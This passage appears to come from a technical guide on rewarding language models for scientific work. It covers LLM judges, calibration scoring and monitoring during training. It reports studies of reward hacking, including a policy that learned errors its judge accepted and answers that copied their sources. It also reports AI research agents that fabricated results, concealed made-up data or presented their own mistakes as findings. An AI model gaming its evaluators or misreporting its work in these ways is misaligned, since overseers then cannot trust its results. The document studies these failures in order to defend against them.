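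A bias toward popular topics could transfer in the same way, because reviewers and citing authors may share it. Drawing on earlier studies, Trehan and Chopra argue that citation measures reflect visibility, prestige and network effects more than quality. In one of Tong's published examples, the judge correctly predicts that a report on training language models with reinforcement learning will get more citations than a formally verified method for learning trajectories. The accompanying comment praises the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". This approach helps predict citations, but using it as a reward would steer a policy away from careful work in small fields.

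Early citation counts can also be misleading. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total citations it is expected to receive over time, but their labels use the citations it has so far. Suppose one paper has 40 citations after two years and 50 after twenty, while another has 5 and then 500. A label based on the two-year counts would favor the first paper and train the judge to reject work like the other. Einstein's long-rejected hypothesis about particles of light might have done badly in such a comparison.

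Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss papers that are recognized late. Their accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, because the test labels have the same weakness. Training only on older papers would allow more time for recognition, but the judge would learn the preferences of an earlier decade. A more direct check would be to train a judge on citation counts as of 2012 and see how it ranks papers that by 2026 had overtaken the ones they were paired with.

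## Testing an automated judge before training against it

Whether a developer starts from rubrics, published papers or citations, the reward usually comes from a model that scores text, and training amplifies that model's mistakes. A developer can find many of them beforehand in five steps:

1. Have experts label outputs from the policy that will undergo training.
2. Measure how many bad outputs the judge accepts, before looking at its overall accuracy.
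3. Swap the order of paired texts, reword the question without changing its meaning, and count how many verdicts change.
4. Have the judge compare human text with machine text, and check its choices against those of experts who don't know which is which.
5. Attack the judge with polished wrong answers.

### How bad ideas can earn most of the rewards

Suppose 2% of a policy's ideas are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the judge accepts 18 of the 20 good ones and 49 of the 980 bad ones, so only 18 of its 67 rewards, or 27%, go to good ideas. This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy, because the judge classifies about 95% of the ideas correctly, while a judge that rejected every idea would classify 98% correctly.

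With 16 ideas per group, only bad ideas would earn a reward in about 42% of GRPO groups, and at least one good idea would earn a reward in 25%. No idea would earn a reward in the remaining third, so the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

False positives matter much more here than missed good ideas. If the judge accepted every good idea, the share of rewards that go to good ideas would rise only from 27% to 29%. If it instead accepted 1% of bad ideas rather than 5%, that share would rise from 27% to 65%.

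Measuring a low false positive rate takes many labels. If a judge accepts 15 of 300 bad ideas, its true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, which puts the share of deserved rewards between 38% and 19%. Even if it accepts none of the 300, the true rate could be as high as 1%. The test set will usually contain a larger share of good ideas than the policy produces. As with the debating panel, the developer therefore has to recalculate the share of deserved rewards for the policy's own output.

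At least two experts should label each output, since experts often disagree. For the false positive test, it makes sense to use only outputs that all of them reject. Otherwise some of the judge's apparent errors will be matters of opinion.

### What 25,139 sets of expert ratings showed

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected far more labels than most developers could. They started from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's research puzzle, background and hypotheses. To prevent leaks, Bao and colleagues discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence that closely resembled those hypotheses. They then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the remaining material.

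Each paper's authors rated five of the machine hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true on scales from 1 to 9, and rated their own willingness to pursue each one. 6,749 scientists took part, and removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

Three LLM judges then rated the hypotheses with the same rubric. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any criterion, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The main problem was that the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the experts gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

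If the reward depends on a fixed passing score, such a judge will accept most bad ideas. Without a passing score, GRPO depends on the judge ranking the hypotheses correctly. Bao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, with both hypotheses in each pair rated by the same scientist. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher.

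| Evaluator | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate ratings | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct comparison | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1, separate ratings | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1, direct comparison | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, separate ratings | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct comparison | 61% | 59% | 61% |
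| Skywork, a general-purpose reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Reward model trained on the biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on the social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The separate ratings probably fall below 50% because a judge often gave both hypotheses the same score, and a tie matches neither preference. Direct comparison avoids ties, but the judges' choices changed when the researchers replaced the question with a logically equivalent one. Order can matter as much as wording, so a developer should count only verdicts that stay the same when the order of the options is swapped, as in the main test of the citation judge.

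The last two rows show versions of Qwen3-14B that Bao and colleagues trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a margin that grows with the difference between the two ratings, and tested each on its own field. These models did better than every judge, but they led direct comparison by o4-mini with web search by only 3 to 8 points. They also beat the 61% rate at which independent conference reviewers agreed about which of two submissions was better. That is a loose benchmark, because the reviewers were comparing whole papers by different people.

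A reward model trained on one criterion can favor hypotheses that are worse on another. Versions trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time, depending on the field. Used alone as a reward, such a model would probably push a policy toward hypotheses that are harder to test. One model trained on all three criteria worked about as well as three separate models.

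### Why the experts are an imperfect target

The scientists favored hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between embeddings. When one hypothesis's similarity was 0.1 higher than another's, the scientist tended to rate it about 0.3 points more probable and 0.2 points more feasible, but 0.3 points less novel. Scientists were also more willing to pursue the more similar hypothesis than those ratings alone would predict.

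This may not all be bias. The authors had already tested their own hypotheses, so a machine hypothesis that resembled a confirmed one was more likely to be true. But a policy trained on such ratings would learn to stay close to what researchers already think.

Willingness to pursue a hypothesis would make an especially conservative reward. It rose by 0.31 points for each additional point of probability, but only 0.13 for each point of feasibility and 0.12 for each point of novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI-generated hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower. All participants knew the hypotheses came from AI, so a reward model trained on their willingness may partly learn a reluctance to use AI. Experts who don't know the source would give cleaner labels.

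### Hypotheses that predict no effect

A set of machine-generated hypotheses is also an incomplete test for a judge, because some kinds of hypothesis rarely appear in it. One such kind is the *substantive null hypothesis*, which predicts that an expected effect is absent. For example, if most growers believe that warm roots speed up growth, the claim that heated mats will make no difference to seedlings is informative because it contradicts what they expect.

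Authors proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8% of the preprints, and every model proposed one far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. The gap remained when the models received the paper's introduction or could search the web. Reasoning models' hypotheses were about as diverse as those from human authors, so general uniformity doesn't explain the gap.

One possible cause is that journals publish few null results, so models rarely see them. Training on human preferences can also make a model too agreeable, but base models, which have not had that training, did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The effects may extend to published research. Among 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bao and colleagues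 can't say how much of that increase AI caused.

Reinforcement learning won't restore null hypotheses on its own, because it can reinforce only what the policy writes. A developer who wants them would have to add examples or ask for them in the prompt. The judge's test set should also include some null hypotheses that experts consider good and some they consider pointless, since a judge that scores them all low would make the shortage worse.

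### The novelty mirage

When Bao and colleagues had LLM judges rate both the machine hypotheses and the authors' own, the judges rated the machine hypotheses as more novel. DeepSeek R1 gave the machine hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them averages of 6.67 and 4.36. But the scientists had rated only the machine hypotheses, so we can't tell from this survey whether the judges were wrong.

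Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared LLM judges with experts on research questions. They reconstructed 1,434 questions pursued in 746 computer-science papers, then gave language models the earlier papers behind each question and asked each model to write five questions of its own. For 50 cases, two experts and two LLM judges decided whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts did not know which was which.

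| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts gave the same verdict 60% of the time, but each judge agreed with each expert only 22% to 40% of the time. Sinhahajari and colleagues call the judges' high scores for machine-generated questions a "novelty mirage".

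Taking the best of five gives GPT-5.5 an advantage over a single human question. If the researchers used the judges' own scores to choose the best question, that choice partly produced the judges' preference, although training selects for high judge scores far more strongly. Hindsight might also partly explain the experts' preference, since the researchers reconstructed the authors' questions from finished papers. But writing style is unlikely to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference, because Gemini worded the authors' questions itself during the reconstruction and still preferred GPT-5.5's.

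Comparing outputs directly, which helped in the hypothesis survey, made the judge's disagreement with experts worse here. When Gemini scored each question separately, it rated GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' on non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When Gemini saw the questions side by side, that figure rose to 79.3%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 43.3% to 53.3%.

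The experts said that many machine questions were narrow and too closely tied to one background paper. Embeddings did not detect this, because they placed the authors' questions closer to the background papers than the models' questions. Gemini did detect it when asked to rate how closely each question was tied to its source, on a scale from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35. So the judge could detect narrowness but apparently didn't account for it when rating novelty. A developer could add a separate penalty for narrowness to the reward.

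### Testing a novelty score with planted copies

Some tests of a novelty score need no expert labels. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, use three rules that any such score should usually follow. A paper's score should fall when the earlier work used for comparison covers more of its content, rise when that work is less relevant, and fall when that work is more recent. To test the first rule, they add a copy of the paper to the comparison set and check whether its score drops.

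Two metrics based on embeddings detected exact copies and paraphrases almost every time. They did much worse when the researchers took a quarter of a paper's claims, paraphrased them and scattered them among different earlier papers. One metric's score fell in 66% of cases and the other's in 53%. In real overlap, the parts of an idea have often already been published in different places. None of the ten systems did well on every test.

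The same study gives a reason to be careful about using reviewers' novelty scores as labels. Liu and Zhai tested RAG-Novelty, an LLM-based system that compares a paper with similar papers it retrieves, on 200 conference submissions, half with very high novelty scores and half with very low ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. But when Liu and Zhai replaced the information about the similar papers with information about a random paper's neighbors, the correlation was still 0.68. The system also failed to detect an exact copy of the paper. Its scores seem to have depended mainly on how good the title and abstract sounded.

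They also found that the correlation vanished among accepted papers, and take this as evidence that the scores reflect general quality. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because their figures imply that 88 of the 89 accepted papers came from the high-novelty half, which left hardly any differences in novelty to detect. A developer can easily repeat the swap on any judge that looks up earlier work.

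### Attacking the judge with convincing errors

All these tests use text that has not been optimized against the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied what happens when training optimizes a model's answers against the judge. It used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. Qwen3-4B answered each problem several times and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct one. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. When answering, the model had to use a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. A check against the correct answers measured the results but did not affect training.

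After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had stayed at about 0.20. The policy had learned to make mistakes that were more convincing to the judge, and these mistakes weren't longer than before, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

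If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am$$

At the start, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. When the policy could reason at length and answered 84% of problems correctly, the limit was 0.16 and the gap after training was 0.09. For a policy whose research ideas are good 2% of the time, the gap could be as large as 0.98.

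Other judges accepted many of the same mistakes, although training had never used their verdicts:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (supplied the reward) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, solves the problem before comparing answers | 1.2% | 1.0% |

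Using the three-model panel as the reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A panel protects against mistakes its members make independently, but these models tended to accept the same wrong answers.

A developer can run a version of this attack without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one that the judge rated highest. The judge accepted about 88% of these top-rated programs, but only 29% passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 27% for a random program. To run this test on scientific explanations, experts could grade only the one the judge rated highest out of 16. The wording of the judge's instruction also mattered. On the same programs, judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many under a strict instruction and accepted far too many under a lenient one.

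### Making the judge answer first

The last row of the table shows Zhou's proposed remedy. The judge first solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepts that answer only if it matches its own. It can then accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it could reason, so its false positive rate should be at most about 7%. The measured rate was about 1%, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

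Hiding the policy's answer was not essential. In a smaller test, a judge prompted to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. When used as a training reward, the blind version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the blind judge prevented reward hacking but didn't make the policy better at mathematics.

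The remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding task, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy also needs answers that a program can match exactly. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work and suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or an executable test instead of an answer.

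For a research plan, that might mean listing the possible causes of the taller seedlings before reading the plan, then checking whether the plan can distinguish between them. The approach has a more basic problem with hypotheses, because a judge that accepts only what it would have proposed itself will reject any hypothesis it failed to think of, including the most original ones.

### Do newer judges do better?

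The judges in the hypothesis survey were models from 2025, and those in the mathematics experiment were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro are newer and stronger, and the novelty mirage appeared with both. In more recent tests, judgment also lagged behind other skills. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

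The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge would have to notice that kind of error in a well-written report, and a frontier model missed it in its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees in the next round of tests.

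LLM judges can also favor their own output. This matters for training because the judge is often closely related to the policy, as with the frozen copy that graded research plans. A strong model may prefer its own output because it is better, so a test for this bias should use cases where experts agree that the model's output is worse. The developer counts how often the judge still picks that output, then replaces it with an equally poor one from a different model and counts again. If the judge picks both equally often, it is bad at telling good work from bad, but if it picks its own more often, it is biased toward itself. A judge from another family may help with that bias, but the mathematics experiment suggests that it won't remove errors that all the judges accept.

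## Rewarding claims no stronger than the evidence

A judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones may still reward a policy for *overclaiming*, which means stating a claim more strongly or more broadly than the evidence allows. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) breaks a claim into a hypothesis, its strength, the boundary within which it applies, and its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". A policy can therefore overclaim even when its hypothesis is sensible, by overstating the strength, boundary or status.

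### Four ways to claim too much

Suppose the grower has measured one variety of tomato on the two benches but hasn't tried the heated mats yet. Suppose also that, on this evidence, there is a 30% chance that warm roots explain the difference.

| Kind of overclaiming | Example | Reward that encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence | "Warm roots are almost certainly the reason" | Right-or-wrong scoring |
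| Too wide a scope | "Vegetable seedlings grow taller on warm benches" | A judge of importance or impact |
| Causal language for a correlation | "The warmer bench made the seedlings taller" | Credit for naming a mechanism |
| Reporting work not done | "Heated mats on the west bench closed the gap" | Any judge that reads only the text |

Right-or-wrong scoring rewards a lucky guess as much as knowledge. A claim about all vegetables sounds more important than a claim about one tomato variety, and a judge scoring impact may not check how many varieties the grower measured. A rubric item that requires a mechanism rewards a causal statement even if no one has tested it. A judge that reads only the text can't distinguish a real result from an invented one, such as the made-up benchmark gains in the UG-VR abstract.

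Rewarding resemblance to published papers can teach a model to claim more than the evidence supports. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) found a causal claim in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions from observational studies, which often can't establish causes. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts about AI evaluations generalize from the particular models tested to "AI" as a whole.

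### How often models overclaim

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes: applying a finding to a whole category instead of the people studied, restating a past-tense result in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that, among women with a history of gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o changed the tense and presented the correlation as causal when it wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

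ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while Claude models overgeneralized least. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

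The study measured faithfulness to the source, not truth, so the evidence may have justified some of the broader statements. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but didn't test, that human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, which would teach models to give them. Another possible cause is that models interpret general statements more broadly than authors intend, as *Generics in science communication* (2026) found for two leading models.

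Those models are now old, but Zyskind (2026) ran a related test on six newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*. The models had to find out whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, which came from newly accepted papers that the search excluded. The models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered all or nearly all of a question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims, so they could usually recognize the overstatement.

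The same answers were too cautious about what was new. When Astra had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. A reward for hedging would probably make such plain statements even rarer. Zyskind instead assembled each answer from the model's separate judgment and its checks of the cited papers, which raised the share of answers with a plain statement from 8% to 95%.

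Reporting work not done is the most serious kind of overclaiming. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Beel and colleagues that found wrong or hallucinated numbers in four of seven AI-written manuscripts. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI research agents fabricate or misrepresent results when under pressure to finish a task. Failures and flawed outputs together made up 34.2% of 231 runs, but the benchmark creates this pressure deliberately, so this isn't a rate for ordinary use. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found less blatant misreporting in two automated research systems, which sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper.

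A judge has little chance of spotting hidden research failures from the manuscript alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an audit in which accuracy at spotting them was 53.7% from the manuscript alone, where guessing would score about 50% because the test set was balanced, and 81.5% with files from the research process. A reward for completed research should therefore come from a scorer that can read the code and logs. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that links its claims to sources, code and experiments. In a retrospective audit, 3.6–16.7% of the system's claims did not match what they were linked to, and all three comparison systems had higher rates.

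### Making confidence count

Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true and $q$ the confidence that the policy states. A right-or-wrong reward is 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise, so its average is $p$, whatever $q$ is. A claim with a 30% chance of being true gets an average reward of 0.30 whether the policy states 90% confidence or 30%. Under GRPO, two outputs that give the same answer with different confidence get the same advantage, so training does not directly favor the one whose confidence matches $p$.

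A *proper scoring rule* fixes this by giving the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \left(q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\right)^2$$

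Here $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The average is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the policy loses the square of the distance between its stated confidence and the true probability. For a claim with a 30% chance of being true:

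| Stated confidence | Reward if true | Reward if false | Average | Average under right-or-wrong scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The reward still needs the correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, a policy could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. With both terms, a calibrated answer earns $p^2$ on average, so the policy does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

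The weight on the Brier penalty also matters. If the penalty counts double, a calibrated answer earns $2p^2 - p$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12, while "Unknown" with zero confidence would earn 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that sometimes lacked the passages needed to answer them. With the double penalty, the model learned to sometimes answer "Unknown" with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under right-or-wrong scoring. Accuracy was 63% and 20% with the single penalty, and close to zero with the Brier penalty alone.

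The effect varied a lot between datasets. The double penalty wiped out accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed it on another.

A developer who wants the policy to decline some questions should deliberately choose how confident it must be to answer. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

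### What training on calibration achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, after removing one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of them. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. This calibration error was 0.37 after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with their own reward, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%).

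The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar material. On six other question sets, including graduate-level science questions, the average error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 after calibration training. The calibration-trained model still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Asking for an analysis of uncertainty could not replace the calibration reward, since it lowered the right-or-wrong model's error on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

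Predicting experiments whose results vary by chance is a closer test for scientific hypotheses. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, asked a 4-billion-parameter model how likely it was that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a group of other genes. The reward was another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome observed in real experiments. Ordinary GRPO still produced a badly overconfident model, with a calibration error of 0.29. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation cut the error to 0.04. Accuracy was nearly the same in both cases (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

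Dividing by the standard deviation can reward overconfidence. Suppose the true chance of an effect is 70%, and half of a group's outputs state 0.7 while the other half state 0.9. Under the Brier score, the 0.9 outputs score 0.08 better than the others if the effect appears and 0.32 worse if it doesn't. On average they score 0.04 worse, as they should. But dividing by the standard deviation gives them an advantage of +1 if the effect appears and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the size of the gap. Their average advantage is therefore +0.4, and training pushes confidence up.

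Bereket and Leskovec trained and tested their model on equal numbers of strong effects and non-effects, but strong effects are rare in the original data. Without a correction, a model whose probabilities are right for the balanced set would probably greatly overestimate the chance of a strong effect in a real screen.

Researchers have since extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents to forecast real events and computes the Brier reward once the outcome is known. It doesn't need the correctness term because the question fixes the event, so the agent can't choose a different one that is sure not to happen. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to rationalize them. A well-argued forecast of 70% looks wrong three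 times in ten, and in those cases training favors whatever argument led to a lower forecast.

### Checking each claim against its evidence

Calibration rewards need an outcome for every claim, but a scientific text may contain dozens of claims that no experiment will settle during training. A developer can instead split the text into claims, have a checker compare each one with sources, and reward the share that the sources support. But the policy can then raise its score by making only a few safe claims, because these are easier to support than many informative ones.

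Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding factual precision alone led to shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well created a different loophole. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

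$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that the evidence supports. An LLM judge decides whether the answer is better than one from a reference model, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. Under the first term alone, an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91, and an answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.88. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, the second term would add 0.24 to the first answer's score and 0.38 to the second's, so the more detailed answer would score higher, with 1.27 against 1.15. On six benchmarks, the trained model's share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while its answers became 23% more detailed.

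A model can also score well by copying its sources. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions from retrieved passages, rewarding it for the share of its sentences that were supported. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of words copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. A measure of whether answers contained the correct facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6. When the researchers penalized copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

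Their solution credits each sentence separately, and only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Each sentence then gets its own advantage by comparing it with all the sentences in the group. One answer contained a copied sentence, an empty one and a well-supported one. GRPO had reinforced all three equally, while the new method reinforces only the well-supported sentence and makes the other two less likely. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. LLM judges rated the full answers no better than the untrained models' answers, so readers may not find them more useful.

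Citations need separate checks. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model for medical reasoning, limits how much evidence the model can retrieve, because it could otherwise cite many observations for each claim on the chance that one fits. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) looked for citations that a model adds to a statement after the fact. These were about as common in two search agents trained on answer correctness as in the models they started from, so rewarding correct answers did little to reduce them.

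Most of these checkers test whether a source supports a claim, which is too coarse to catch overclaims. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) rates a statement as fully supported if the source backs most of its information and the two are almost identical. It could accept "lowers the risk" when the source reads "was associated with a lower risk", because only the verb has changed. *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that leading models often label overstated claims as fully supported.

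A better checker would compare confidence, scope and causal wording separately. For the claim about vegetable seedlings, it would check which plants the grower measured and whether anyone changed the temperature while keeping the light the same. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score how far a claim goes beyond the evidence in its own paper, using more than 10,000 examples from machine-learning conferences. Eight language models labeled the examples, and the researchers used peer-review comments to calibrate the scores. A developer would still have to test such a scorer for excessive caution. *CalBrief* (2026) found that three models tended to understate the strength of evidence, mainly because of the number of strength labels they could choose from.

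### Bold hypotheses with low stated probabilities

A new hypothesis goes beyond the existing evidence by definition, so a reward for supported claims gives no credit for proposing one. The developer can instead limit the evidence check to statements about what is known or what someone has done, and have the model put its hypothesis in a separate field with a probability. The model can then write "Warm roots explain the difference (30%)" without overclaiming, even though the evidence is weak.

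The reward from Damani and colleagues only partly answers the objection that rewarding honesty must discourage boldness. If a hypothesis has probability $p$ of being true and the policy reports that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is $p^2$, which is never negative, even for a long shot. But a hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true averages only 0.01, while a prediction with a 95% chance averages 0.90. A policy that can choose its own hypotheses will therefore learn to make safe predictions, such as that seedlings without water will die. This problem disappears when the prompt supplies the hypothesis.

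One possible remedy is to pay for improving on what people already expect. Let $b$ be the probability that a baseline forecaster gives the hypothesis, and let $z$ be 1 if it turns out true and 0 if not. The reward is the reduction in the Brier score:

$$R = (b - z)^2 - (q - z)^2$$

If the policy is calibrated, this reward averages $(p-b)^2$. The prediction about unwatered seedlings earns almost nothing because the baseline already gives it a probability near 1. If the baseline gives a 5% chance to the claim that heated mats make no difference, and the policy has good reason to give it 40%, the policy earns 0.12 on average, even though the claim is probably false. Such a reward might also encourage models to propose null hypotheses, which they rarely do.

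None of these studies tried this reward, and it has weaknesses. It would credit the policy for a plausible falsehood that it labels as certainly false, so the developer should count only hypotheses that the policy rates as more likely than the baseline does. A policy could also favor obscure topics on which the baseline's estimates are poor.

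## Finding and repairing reward hacking during training

Tests before training use outputs from a policy that hasn't yet adapted to the reward, so the developer has to keep checking as the policy changes. Most of the checks are the same whether the reward comes from a program, a rubric or a reward model.

### What to log

The training reward rises whether the policy improves or cheats, so it can't reveal hacking by itself. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* therefore has the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger held-out judge from another company (Claude Sonnet 4.6) grade the same answers to a separate set of questions. The warning sign is one judge's scores falling while the other's rise. The size of the gap between them means little, because a judge that is always too lenient shifts its scores by a constant.

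The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so using it to grade the outputs from one training step in every 20 costs about as much as running the training judge over all 20 steps.

Rubric rewards allow a check for hacking that takes less compute. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In four runs, the gap closely followed the scores of a panel of three stronger models (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The training reward couldn't be used to decide when to stop, because it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

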